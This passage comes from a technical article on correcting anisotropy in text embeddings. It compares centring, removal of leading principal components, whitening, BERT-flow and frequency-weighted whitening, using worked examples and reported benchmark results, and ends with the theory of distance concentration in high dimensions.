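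Li and colleagues tested this by adding a cosine penalty while fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B for retrieval. On a dataset of financial questions, the penalty reduced the average cosine similarity between documents from 0.801 to 0.139. The nDCG@10 score was 35.5 with and without the penalty, and the model did not become consistently more robust to altered queries. Under the simple offset model, the retrieval score should not change, because lowering the baseline leaves the documents in the same order.

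## How to centre, remove leading directions and whiten

Users can change the geometry of existing embeddings without retraining the model. The usual corrections estimate a mean, and often a covariance matrix, from a reference set of vectors, then apply one fixed transformation to every vector. Stronger corrections remove more of the anisotropy and any information it carried.

Three points in a plane show how much the choice matters. Suppose a large reference set has mean (10, 0), and its two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 0.25. Three items from this collection are

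A = (13, 0.5), B = (13, −0.5), C = (7, 0.5)

The raw cosine is 0.997 for A and B and 0.9995 for A and C, so C is A's nearest neighbour by a tiny margin. By Euclidean distance, B is closer to A, at a distance of 1 compared with 6 for C.

### Centring

Centring subtracts the reference mean μ from every vector x:

x′ = x − μ, where μ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ

In the example, A becomes (3, 0.5), B becomes (3, −0.5) and C becomes (−3, 0.5). The cosine of A and B falls to 0.946, but the cosine of A and C falls to −0.946, so B is now A's nearest neighbour.

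Centring removes the shared offset without changing the distances or the covariance matrix. Here, 97% of the variance still lies along the first axis, so both cosines remain close to 1 or −1.

The average cosine can stay above zero after centring, because it depends on the mean of the vectors once they are scaled to length one. Suppose a quarter of a collection lies at 3 on a line and the rest at −1. The mean is 0, but scaling the points to length one moves them to 1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and an average cosine of 0.25. The average cosine is therefore worth measuring again after centring.

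### Removing the leading directions

All-but-the-top also removes the directions with the largest variance. Mu and Viswanath start by centring the vectors and computing their principal components u₁, u₂ and so on. They then subtract each vector's part along the first D components:

x″ = x′ − Σ (uᵢ · x′) uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to D

With D = 1, the first coordinate of each vector in the example becomes 0. A and C both become (0, 0.5) and B becomes (0, −0.5), so C is A's nearest neighbour again, now with a cosine of 1. No later step can recover the difference between A and C from the transformed vectors.

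Removing the leading directions leaves the variances of the others unchanged, so the embeddings can still vary more in some directions than in others. It is also the opposite of the usual practice in noise reduction, which is to discard the weakest directions. Mu and Viswanath justify it by showing that a word's position along the first two components depends strongly on its frequency. That is a good reason to remove those components from word vectors, but in a collection of documents the leading component might separate two topics that a user wants to keep apart.

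The formula printed in their paper uses the uncentred vector x in the dot product. Implemented as printed, it turns A into (3 − 13, 0.5), or (−10, 0.5), and gives B and C a first coordinate of −10 as well. This brings back the offset, and the cosine of A and B is 0.995. Since the stated aim is to eliminate the mean, the dot product should use the centred vector.

### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, derive it from the covariance matrix S, which factors as

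S = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues. Treating each vector as a row, the transformation is

z = (x − μ)W, where W = UΛ^(−1/2)

Multiplying by U rotates the centred vectors onto the principal components, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. The new covariance matrix is WᵀSW, which reduces to the identity because UᵀU is the identity. In the example, the standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, so A becomes (1, 1), B becomes (1, −1) and C becomes (−1, 1). A's cosines with B and C are now both 0.

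*WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses the same formula but does not divide the covariance matrix by N. This shrinks all the vectors by the same factor, so the cosines are unchanged. *WhiteningBERT* also notes earlier uses of whitening in image retrieval and in matching word vectors between languages.

Whitening removes correlations between coordinates, which standardisation cannot do. It would turn the earlier tilted ellipse into a circle.

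Whitening doesn't remove structure that the covariance matrix cannot describe, such as gaps between clusters. The two clusters in the earlier 768-dimensional cloud are still clearly separate after whitening. But the axis between them now has the same variance as each of the other 767 directions, so the average cosine within a cluster falls from about 0.5 to 0.001. This is far smaller than the chance variation in cosines in 768 dimensions, so cosines no longer show which cluster an item belongs to.

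To save storage, Su and colleagues optionally keep only the first k columns of W, which discards the directions with the smallest variance. All-but-the-top discards the largest, and the example shows how different the results can be:

| Transformation | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.9995 | C |
| Centring | 0.946 | −0.946 | B |
| All-but-the-top, D = 1 | −1 | 1 | C |
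| Whitening | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Whitening, k = 1 | 1 | −1 | B |

Which answer is right depends on what the coordinates represent and what the user wants. If the first coordinate separates medical texts from legal ones and the user wants texts on the same subject, B is the better match. If the first coordinate reflects text length and the second reflects meaning, C is better. A tie is right only if a difference of one standard deviation matters equally in both coordinates.

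Su and colleagues argue that the cosine formula assumes perpendicular axes with equal units, and that anisotropy suggests the embeddings' axes are not like this. This argument is only a heuristic, because a collection can have unequal variances even on such axes if its items differ more in some respects than in others. Whitening means choosing to count all those respects equally.

### PCA, ZCA and other rotations

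Several versions of whitening are in use, and they differ only by a rotation. The dot product of two whitened vectors is

(x − μ) S⁻¹ (y − μ)ᵀ

so any matrix W for which WWᵀ = S⁻¹ gives the same dot products, lengths and cosines. The version above is PCA whitening. ZCA whitening uses UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which rotates the result back towards the original axes. This can help if another program expects each coordinate to keep roughly its old role, but it makes no difference to a similarity search.

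The choice between PCA and ZCA whitening matters when reducing dimensions by dropping the last columns. These columns hold the directions that had the smallest variance if the table was PCA-whitened, but with ZCA they correspond roughly to the last of the original coordinates, which have no special status.

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, compare PCA, ZCA and three other versions of whitening. Two of those three use the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix, which requires standardising the vectors first. The printed formulas omit that step, and without it the covariance matrix of the output is generally not the identity. If two supposedly full whitenings of the same data give different cosines, the cause is probably an error like this or how they handle eigenvalues close to zero.

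### BERT-flow

*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) replaces the linear map with a flow model, a learned invertible map to a Gaussian. BERT stays fixed. Each main layer of the flow network, BERT-flow, splits a vector into two parts, leaves the first unchanged and adds a learned function of the first to the second. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so the map is invertible. Training maximises the probability density of the reference embeddings under the model, which is the Gaussian density at the transformed point multiplied by a factor for how much the map stretches or compresses space there. Because the map is nonlinear, it can correct curved and lopsided shapes that whitening cannot. Li, Zhou and colleagues emphasise that it discards no information, unlike all-but-the-top, but full whitening discards none either, and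 an invertible map can still change which items are neighbours. The Gaussian target doesn't determine the neighbours, because rotating each spherical shell of a Gaussian cloud by a different angle leaves the distribution unchanged but alters the cosines between points in different shells. The result therefore depends partly on the network's design and how long it trains. *TSDAE* (2021) reports that an independent implementation reproduced the published results, while *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) mentions later criticism of the resources needed for training.

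### Choosing the reference set

The results of all these methods depend on which vectors are used to compute the mean and covariance. If the reference set in the three-point example had a mean of (13, 0) instead of (10, 0), centring would give A and B a cosine of −1 and A and C a cosine of 0.08. C would then be A's nearest neighbour instead of B.

Su and colleagues, like Li, Zhou and colleagues before them, tried two kinds of reference set for sentence similarity. The first was a large set of sentences from natural language inference (NLI) datasets, which pair sentences to test whether one follows from the other. The second was the full target dataset, including the test sentences but not their ratings. Using the target data is reasonable for a fixed archive, where every item is available in advance. It is less realistic for a search system, which has to transform queries that arrive later.

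For a large collection, a sample is enough to fit the transformation. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses whitening to choose training examples for a language model from a pool of two million. The whitening transformation is fitted on a large subset, then applied to all the data.

The scope of the reference set also affects which directions all-but-the-top removes. Mu and Viswanath compute their components from the whole vocabulary, and contrast this with an earlier method by Arora and colleagues that computes one direction from the sentences of each test set. In a set of headlines, for example, that direction might represent what news articles have in common. Removing it makes sense when comparing headlines with each other, but it would hide the difference between news and tweets in a mixed collection.

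Queries and documents need the same transformation W, but they may have different means, for example if the queries are short questions and the documents are long articles. Suppose the system subtracts the document mean from both, leaving the queries with a shared offset δ. The dot product of a query with a centred document x′ then includes the term δ · x′, which is the same for every query. Documents that lie in the direction of δ therefore get higher scores whatever the query is about. Subtracting the queries' own mean from them instead removes this term.

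### How many vectors the estimates need

Centring needs the least data. The squared length of the error in the mean is about the total variance divided by N, the number of reference vectors. For noise with variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions, 1,000 reference vectors give a squared error of about 0.77, compared with about 768 for the squared length of a typical vector. The leading components are also fairly easy to estimate if their variances are much larger than those of the other components.

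Whitening is more demanding because it divides by the smallest eigenvalues, which a small sample underestimates badly. For the same even noise, every true eigenvalue is 1. Random matrix theory gives the approximate range of the eigenvalues in a sample as

(1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))²

| Reference vectors | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 3.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 1.63 |
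| 100,000 | 0.83 | 1.18 |

Whitening with 1,000 vectors would therefore multiply the variance by about 65 in some directions and by 0.28 in others, even though the cloud originally had equal variance in every direction. Ten vectors per dimension is a sensible minimum, and a hundred is much safer.

If N is no larger than d, some eigenvalues are zero and the formula fails. A program may avoid the error by skipping the directions with zero eigenvalues, but the result is useless for comparing the reference vectors with one another. Every pair of them then has a cosine of exactly −1/(N − 1), unless some of the vectors are redundant. For 500 embeddings with 768 coordinates, the cosine is about −0.002 for every pair, whatever the texts are about.

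This is a real risk with large language models. Forooghi and colleagues use datasets of 1,513 to 10,664 items, while their LLaMA embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. A covariance matrix estimated from the smallest dataset alone would have at least 2,584 zero eigenvalues.

Memory is less of a problem, because a program can update the mean and covariance one vector at a time, as Su and colleagues point out. For 768 coordinates it has to store about 590,000 numbers, however many vectors it reads. With μₙ and Sₙ as the values after n vectors, an exact update for the covariance is

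Sₙ₊₁ = n/(n + 1) Sₙ + 1/(n + 1) (x − μₙ)ᵀ(x − μₙ₊₁)

### How many directions to remove or keep

For all-but-the-top, Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about d/100 components, so they removed two or three from GloVe and word2vec. They chose this rule by trial and error rather than from the variance curve, where they saw about ten dominant directions.

For a model with 768 coordinates, the rule gives about eight components to remove. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried removing between 1 and 20 from BERT sentence embeddings, and ten worked best on validation data. After standardisation the best number was six, perhaps because standardisation had already reduced the influence of some dominant coordinates. An analyst without labelled data can check whether each leading component correlates with something irrelevant, such as word frequency or text length, and remove only those that do.

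For whitening with a dimension cut, Su and colleagues recommend keeping about a third of the dimensions. This is only a rough guide. In their results with the base version of BERT, the best number of dimensions to keep, k, ranged from 67 to 759 out of 768, depending on the test set and the reference set. Scores often changed little over a wide range of k, so a third is a reasonable choice for saving storage. To find the best k for a particular task, the analyst needs labelled data that is kept separate from the final test data.

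### Shrinkage

Cutting dimensions is an abrupt way to deal with small eigenvalues. Shrinkage is gentler, moving every eigenvalue part of the way towards their average λ̄ before whitening:

λᵢ′ = (1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄

An α of 0 gives full whitening, and an α of 1 gives the same cosines as centring. Values in between limit how much the transformation can magnify a weak direction. In the example, λ̄ is 4.625, so an α of 0.1 changes the eigenvalues from 9 and 0.25 to 8.56 and 0.69. A then has a cosine of 0.49 with B and −0.49 with C, so even this small amount of shrinkage breaks the tie under full whitening and makes B the nearest neighbour of A.

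If the second coordinate's variance of 0.25 were mostly noise, full whitening would give that noise as much weight as the first coordinate. Statistical packages can estimate α automatically, but they usually optimise for an accurate covariance matrix, which may not give the most meaningful similarities. A few labelled examples are a better guide for choosing α.

### Weighting words by frequency

A table of static word vectors has one row per word, so an ordinary average gives "the" the same weight as "isotropy". Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, point out that "the" is more than a million times as frequent as "isotropy" in English text. Their method is named after Zipf's law, which describes this very uneven distribution of word frequencies. Rows sampled at random from the table include words such as "scintillation", "rubato" and "monocyte", whereas words sampled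 at random from running text are mostly ones like "the", "of" and "for".

Word frequency affects the mean because frequent and rare words tend to occupy different regions. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that in BERT's input embedding table, the vectors for the 100 most frequent words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for words outside the top 5,000.

Suppose a vocabulary has one common word with the value 10 in some coordinate and nine rare words with the value 0. The common word makes up 91% of running text, and each rare word makes up 1%. The unweighted mean over the vocabulary is 1, but the mean over the text is 9.1. Subtracting 1 from each word's value still leaves a typical passage with an average of 8.1, so averaged sentence vectors share a large offset, which subtracting 9.1 instead would remove.

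Zipfian whitening uses each word's frequency p(w), as a share of all the words in the text, to estimate both the mean and the covariance:

μ = Σ p(w) w

S = Σ p(w) (w − μ)ᵀ(w − μ)

The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary whitening. The frequencies affect only the estimates, and the program does not multiply the final word vectors by them.

Giving common words more weight in the mean makes them less influential after the mean is subtracted. In the example, subtracting 9.1 leaves the common word at 0.9 and moves the rare words to −9.1, so a rare word has far more effect on the average of a sentence. Yokoi and colleagues found the same pattern among the 500 most frequent words in GloVe, where the less frequent words had longer vectors after Zipfian whitening but not after ordinary whitening. This helps when comparing sentences, because it is easier to infer a sentence's subject from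 "isotropy" than from "the".

Yokoi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on a version of the partition function Z(c) that weights each word by its frequency. Zipfian whitening makes this function the same in every direction, up to the second-order terms of its expansion. An ideally trained word2vec model would have the same property. But they acknowledge that a constant Z(c) is only a necessary condition, so the theory doesn't prove that whitening turns one kind of model into the other.

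Yokoi and colleagues normally take word frequencies from the embeddings' training data or a standard large corpus. They got better results with frequencies from the evaluation texts, which can be counted without labels. For a medical archive, for example, one could use the archive's own word counts, since "patient" is much less informative there than in general English.

Frequency weights are mainly for tables with one row per vocabulary item, such as word2vec, GloVe or an unembedding matrix. Contextual embeddings from running text do not need them. A word that occurs 1,000 times contributes 1,000 vectors, so an ordinary average already reflects its frequency. The same is roughly true of mean-pooled sentence embeddings, because each sentence vector is an average of token vectors.

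## When whitening recovers meaning and when it destroys it

Zipfian whitening raised the agreement between GloVe vectors and human ratings by 21 points, while ordinary whitening cut a language model's accuracy on customer reviews by 30 points. The two experiments used the embeddings for different purposes, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The papers multiply their correlations by 100, and most figures below use that scale.

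### Word vectors and human ratings

All-but-the-top improves static word vectors modestly. Mu and Viswanath removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, then compared the cosines with human ratings on seven lists of word pairs. The average Spearman correlation rose from 60.7 to 61.7 for word2vec and from 59.4 to 61.9 for GloVe. Mu and Viswanath call the improvement consistent, but GloVe's correlation fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on RG65, a list of only 65 pairs.

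They also represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and tested the averages on 21 sets of rated sentence pairs. Correction raised the Pearson correlation with the ratings from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec, which left corrected GloVe below uncorrected word2vec.

Yokoi and colleagues compared several corrections on the sentence benchmark STS-B, again with averaged word vectors. "Weighted" means that the estimates take word frequencies into account.

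| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Centring | 45.17 | 55.85 |
| Weighted centring | 52.25 | 58.84 |
| All-but-the-top | 54.28 | 56.98 |
| Whitening | 52.21 | 56.03 |
| Zipfian (weighted) whitening | 66.92 | 66.50 |

Unweighted whitening helped GloVe but slightly harmed word2vec. Zipfian whitening greatly improved both and beat a method designed for sentence vectors, which scored 58.70 and 63.04. GloVe's gain is large partly because its starting score was low, since *WhiteningBERT* lists 58.02 for averaged GloVe vectors on the same benchmark. Zipfian whitening would still be nine points ahead of that.

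### Sentence embeddings from BERT

The best-known results for BERT-flow and whitening date from 2020 and 2021. They come from models trained to predict missing words but not to compare sentences. Li and colleagues and Su and colleagues both averaged the first and last layers of BERT-base and tested the result on seven sets of rated sentence pairs, using the two reference sets described earlier, NLI sentences and the target data.

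| Correction | Fitted on | STS-B | SICK-R | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.04 | 63.75 | 63.7 |
| BERT-flow | NLI | 58.56 | 65.44 | 65.4 |
| BERT-flow | Target | 70.72 | 63.11 | 69.6 |
| Whitening | NLI | 68.19 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Whitening | Target | 71.34 | 60.6 | 69.2 |

The choice of reference set mattered as much as the choice of method. BERT-flow gained 5.9 points on average when Li and colleagues fitted it on the target sentences, but only 1.7 when they fitted it on NLI sentences. Their introduction reports an average gain of 8.16 points, but that is for the larger BERT model, fitted on the target data. If a search system has to be fitted without its future queries, its gain will probably be closer to the NLI results.

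Whitening performed about as well as BERT-flow on the target data and better on NLI data, and it needed far less computation. BERT-flow's gain depends on the similarity measure. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* cites a study in which BERT-flow did worse than plain averaged BERT vectors when Euclidean distance replaced cosine.

Whitening generally improved scores, but SICK-R, a set of sentence pairs rated for relatedness, is an exception. Whitening on the target data lowered its score by about three points. Keeping only the 256 directions with the largest variance recovered about half of that loss. When the whitening used NLI data instead, keeping 256 directions raised the score to 64.9, slightly above the 63.75 without whitening. Part of the damage therefore came from magnifying weak directions, because full whitening gives all directions equal influence.

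*WhiteningBERT* found the same exception. Whitening raised the average score across seven datasets from 62.97 to 67.76 for BERT, from 59.53 to 67.72 for RoBERTa and from 64.12 to 68.30 for DistilBERT. On SICK, however, these three models and LaBSE each lost between 1.2 and 5.5 points.

In these experiments, whitening added 4.8 points, less than either of two changes to how the embedding was computed. BERT averaged 33.47 when the embedding was the last layer's summary token and 55.96 when it was the mean of all tokens in that layer. Including the first layer in the mean raised the average to 62.97.

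Li and colleagues found that BERT's raw similarities followed shared wording too closely, at the expense of meaning, and that BERT-flow reduced this tendency. This suggests why whitening helps BERT. If much of the variance in its embeddings reflects surface wording, giving that variance less weight should improve agreement with ratings of meaning.

### Models trained for similarity

LaBSE was trained to place translations of the same sentence close together. Whitening raised its average only from 71.56 to 71.71, and *WhiteningBERT* attributes this small gain to the already high quality of LaBSE's embeddings. Su and colleagues also whitened Sentence-BERT (SBERT), which was trained on labelled NLI pairs. Its average rose from 75.0 to 76.8 when the whitening was fitted on NLI data and to 76.6 when it was fitted on the target data. Even without whitening, SBERT scored five points higher than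 the best whitened BERT-base, so choosing a model trained for similarity helps more than whitening one that wasn't.

Forooghi and colleagues tested newer models in 2024 and found that whitening improved similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA models that had not been tuned further, but generally not for fine-tuned embedding models. Whitening lowered the scores of OpenAI's small third-generation embedding model. They found no benefit for SimCSE, which agrees with an earlier study.

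The gains on SBERT seem to conflict with this, but Su and colleagues averaged its first and last layers, while Forooghi and colleagues used each fine-tuned model's own method of producing embeddings. Including the first layer may have brought back variance that fine-tuning had not shaped.

Contrastive training acts directly on the cosine and can give more variance to directions that separate unrelated texts and less to directions that don't. The unequal variances may therefore be useful, and whitening discards them. Parupudi's 2026 comparison is consistent with this explanation, since removing ten components helped a group of encoders that were mostly plain language models.

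Similarity ratings are also an incomplete test for search, because a good STS score does not necessarily mean good retrieval (*Generative or Contrastive?*, 2022). *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) tested whitening directly on retrieval, using three embedding models and two datasets, Quora question pairs and MS MARCO. Its search method, Cobweb, arranges the documents in a tree. Whitening improved the results of one version of this search for all three models, including by 24.20% for T5 embeddings on MS MARCO.

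The paper attributes this gain to removing dependencies between coordinates. Removing them may matter more for building a tree than for ranking documents by cosine. The paper reports that whitening helps ordinary dot-product search on anisotropic embeddings, but in some cases it had little effect on the geometry. These results don't justify whitening a current retrieval model's embeddings by default.

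### Classification

Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening harmed classification much more clearly. They trained a classifier without hidden layers on the embeddings of eight models, using seven datasets for tasks such as sentiment, question type and paraphrase. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Dimensions | Original | Whitened | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.47% | 76.28% | −3.2 |
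| SBERT | 768 | 81.67% | 77.61% | −4.1 |
| SimCSE | 768 | 80.10% | 76.65% | −3.5 |
| AnglE-BERT | 768 | 79.51% | 76.98% | −2.5 |
| OpenAI | 1,536 | 84.45% | 77.29% | −7.2 |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.30% | 70.45% | −13.9 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.45% | 66.24% | −15.2 |
| LLaMA2 | 4,096 | 81.39% | 66.40% | −15.0 |

Whitening lowered accuracy in all but one of the 56 comparisons, although the paper says it did so for every model on every dataset. The exception was AnglE-BERT, which rose from 82.66% to 82.80% on question types. Logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests led to the same overall conclusion. Whitening raised LLaMA2's IsoScore from near 0 to near 1, but its average accuracy fell by 15 points, so spreading these embeddings more evenly did not make them more useful.

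Full whitening is invertible, so the losses need explaining. If a linear classifier gives the centred vector x′ the score x′a + b, where a is a column of weights, then the weights W⁻¹a give the whitened vector z = x′W the same score, so any linear boundary that could be drawn between the classes before whitening can still be drawn afterwards.

Whitening changes how easily training finds a good boundary. Gradient descent from small initial weights learns quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and a penalty on large weights also favours these directions. This bias helps if the high-variance directions separate the classes. Whitening removes it, so the classifier can more easily fit noise in the hundreds of other directions.

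Estimation error probably explains much of the damage to the LLaMA models. Whitening lowered LLaMA's accuracy by 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with more than 8,500 items, by 29 points on the question-type set, with 5,956 items, and by 30 on customer reviews, with 3,777. The customer reviews set has fewer items than LLaMA has dimensions (4,096), so it is too small for full whitening. Accuracy fell only 5 points on the smallest dataset, with 1,513 items, but it was just 72% before whitening.

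BERT's losses are harder to attribute to small samples, because on movie reviews it had about 14 items per dimension and still lost 2.2 points. A fair test for a large model would fit the whitening on a much bigger unlabelled collection and include shrinkage. Until someone runs that test, the existing experiment is good evidence against whitening with small samples and moderate evidence against whitening before classification in general.

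Mu and Viswanath had reported the opposite for word vectors. They trained four kinds of neural network on five text-classification datasets and found improvements in 34 of 40 comparisons. But they tried removing 0 to 4 components and reported the best result, which favours the corrected vectors if they chose the number using the test data. The largest gain was for a simple recurrent network on film reviews, from 52.76% to 76.07%. Since 52.76% is close to guessing, the correction may mainly have helped a network that had failed to train. Removing up to four of 300 directions is also a much milder change than whitening thousands of directions.

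### Clustering

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, used text clustering to test whether anisotropy makes sentence embeddings less expressive. They found only a limited effect, whether they looked at the vectors' directions or their Euclidean closeness. Earlier work had corrected anisotropy without establishing how it relates to performance.

Anisotropy caused by a shared offset cannot affect the result of k-means, a common clustering method, however high it makes the average cosine. K-means assigns each item to the cluster whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance, and centring, which removes the offset, leaves those distances unchanged.

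Unequal variances affect k-means, and whitening can make the clusters much harder to find. In the earlier two-cluster cloud, whitening cuts the between-cluster share of the variance from one half to about 0.13%, so random variation in the other directions can easily lead k-means to a different split.

Removing a few directions can help clustering when those directions are unrelated to the clusters. Mu and Viswanath used k-means to group words into categories such as animals, and measured purity, the share of words that end up in the right group. For word2vec, purity rose from 54.43% to 57.72% on a set of 402 words and from 75.00% to 84.09%, or four more words, on a set of 44. For GloVe, purity rose 1.2 points on the 402-word set and didn't change on the 44-word set or a third set. Since centring doesn't affect ordinary k-means, the gains must come from removing the components, which partly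 encode word frequency.

### Survey ratings and the whitened inner product

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, asked whether the geometry of a language model's embedding table matches people's associations with words. They used a survey in which 1,750 people rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. The analysis used 301 words and 28 scales, and the main results are for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

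Each scale was represented by a direction, computed by subtracting one vector from the other in each of ten antonym pairs, scaling the differences to length one and averaging them. The cosine between a word's vector and this direction measures where the word lies on the scale. These cosines correlated with the survey ratings at about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Whitening the embeddings beforehand lowered the average correlation by about 20%.

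Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the loss to overlap between meanings. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind, and the directions for the two scales are similar in the embedding table. Whitening reduces the variance these scales share. If people's ratings of words reflect the same overlap, reducing it makes the model's scale match those ratings less closely.

Their other measurements support this explanation. They computed the correlation between every pair of scales, both in the survey and in the cosines from Gemma-3-12B. The two sets of correlations agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82. The angles between the scale directions matched the survey almost as well, with a correlation of 0.76. The overlap also affected the models' output. For example, moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate winter with "kind". Such side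 effects grew with the cosine between the two directions.

Whitening in this experiment follows a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), who had a different aim. They wanted to change one concept in a language model without changing others, and applied whitening to the unembedding matrix. For two rows e and f, their inner product is

e S⁻¹ fᵀ

where S is the covariance matrix of the rows.

There is a good argument against taking the ordinary dot product between rows for granted. A language model's scores are dot products between rows and hidden vectors, so multiplying every row by an invertible matrix and every hidden vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves the scores unchanged. This can change the angles between rows, so the model's predictions cannot determine which angles are right.

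Whitening uses the vocabulary to determine the inner product. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of concept directions, and the amounts of the different concepts vary independently from token to token. The whitened inner product then makes all the concept directions perpendicular, even if they weren't before. This is useful for concepts that can change separately, such as the gender a word refers to and its language.

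The disagreement is about whether the concepts vary independently. Kindness and softness do not, at least in the survey, though Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces side effects. The whitened inner product may be preferable for editing one concept alone, but anyone measuring human associations should keep the original.

The 20% loss is weaker evidence than the match between the two sets of correlations. Each direction is estimated from only ten antonym pairs, so it is noisy, and whitening magnifies the noise in low-variance directions. Some of the loss could come from this magnified noise rather than from removing meaningful overlap. Whitening with shrinkage would help separate the two explanations.

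### Whether anisotropy is what makes BERT poor at similarity

The gains on BERT made anisotropy a natural explanation for its low scores. Li and colleagues argued that word frequency distorts the space and that rare words are sparsely scattered, leaving regions where meaning is poorly defined. In BERT's input table, the average distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours was 0.77 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.30 for words outside the top 5,000.

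However, the rare words also have longer vectors. Dividing each distance by the average vector length in its group gives 0.81 and 0.90, so most of the apparent difference in scatter comes from vector length, which cosine similarity ignores.

In *Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings not being Semantic?*, Fuster Baggetto and Fresno (2022) concluded that anisotropy is not the root cause of the poor match between BERT's embeddings and meaning. They measured four known biases in the embeddings (word frequency, the splitting of words into pieces, punctuation, and letter case) and the effect of removing each one. The biases contribute to both anisotropy and the poor match, but don't fully explain either.

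If this is right, whitening can improve similarity scores because it reduces the influence of directions that encode frequency or punctuation, not because it also makes the spread of the embeddings more even.

The word-vector results of Yokoi and colleagues fit this argument. Ordinary centring removes the offset that raises the average cosine over the vocabulary, but it lowered the STS-B scores of both GloVe and word2vec, while centring weighted by word frequency raised them. Across original and corrected versions of GloVe, word2vec and fastText, the average cosine correlated with the STS-B score at only 0.04, compared with 0.83 for a frequency-weighted measure of evenness. The versions come from only three sets of vectors, so the 0.83 correlation is less reliable than it looks.

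*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2022) found that multilingual BERT is highly anisotropic even though it has no outlier dimensions, and that making its space more isotropic significantly improved performance. Such an improvement cannot show whether the more even spread helped or whether the correction removed irrelevant biases. To separate the two, an experiment would have to make the spread more even while leaving the biases in place, or remove the biases while keeping the variances unequal.

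### When the large directions carry the answer

A small model shows how one transformation can produce gains and losses. Write each centred vector in terms of its principal components, and let zᵢ be its position along component i, divided by the standard deviation λᵢ^(1/2). The dot product of two centred vectors x and y is then

x · y = Σ λᵢ zᵢ(x) zᵢ(y)

Each direction's weight in the score is its eigenvalue. Whitening sets all the weights to 1, while all-but-the-top sets the largest ones to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

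Now suppose that the similarity a user wants is a sum of the same kind, with weights wᵢ for how much each direction matters to the question. If a score uses weights aᵢ, its Pearson correlation with the wanted similarity over random pairs is

Σ aᵢwᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ wᵢ²)

This is the cosine between the two lists of weights. A correction helps if it brings the score's weights closer to the weights the question requires.

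In an example collection of 100 directions, one has an eigenvalue of 50, nine have 5 and ninety have 1. The table gives the correlation when the wanted similarity depends only on the directions in one of these groups, and equally on each.

| Directions that matter | Centring | All-but-the-top, D = 1 | Whitening | Whitening, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 0.94 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| The next nine | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
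| The smallest ninety | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0 |

Removing the largest direction helps if it mostly reflects word frequency, as in GloVe. Whitening does harm if training has put the useful distinctions into the largest directions, as it may in models tuned for similarity. The second row resembles BERT on SICK-R, where whitening worked better after the weakest directions were removed. Real questions usually draw on several groups at once, so the differences in practice are smaller than in the table.

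The eigenvalues are the same in every row, so a user cannot choose the right correction by measuring anisotropy. The choice depends on how the directions relate to the task. *Analyzing Text Representations by Measuring Task Alignment* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty et al., 2023) reached a similar conclusion for text classification. The study grouped texts by their embeddings at several levels of detail and measured how well the groups matched the labels. Unlike a purely geometric score, this measure uses the labels, and it could explain how well a classifier performed.

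## Testing whether distances have concentrated

Whitening gives every direction the same weight. It also makes the distances between items more alike, because a sum of many equally large random terms varies little relative to its mean. This effect, called distance concentration, can happen in any collection with many independent directions, with or without a shared offset.

### The theorem and its converse

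The standard result comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* They consider a fixed number of points and a query drawn independently of them, and let the dimension d grow. Let X be the distance from the query to a random point. If

Var(X) / E(X)² → 0 as d grows,

then for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest distance is at most (1 + ε) times the nearest approaches 1. The same holds if X is any positive power of the distance.

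The proof divides every distance by the mean distance. Under the condition, each of these ratios converges to 1, so the smallest and largest ratios do too, and so does the largest divided by the smallest. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the nearest neighbour is then no longer meaningful.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse. If the nearest and farthest distances converge in this way, the relative variance must go to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the mean to lie between the smallest and largest values. So in the limit, distances concentrate exactly when the relative variance goes to zero.

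Beyer and colleagues also ran simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, because a limit doesn't determine how distances behave at a particular dimension. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far.

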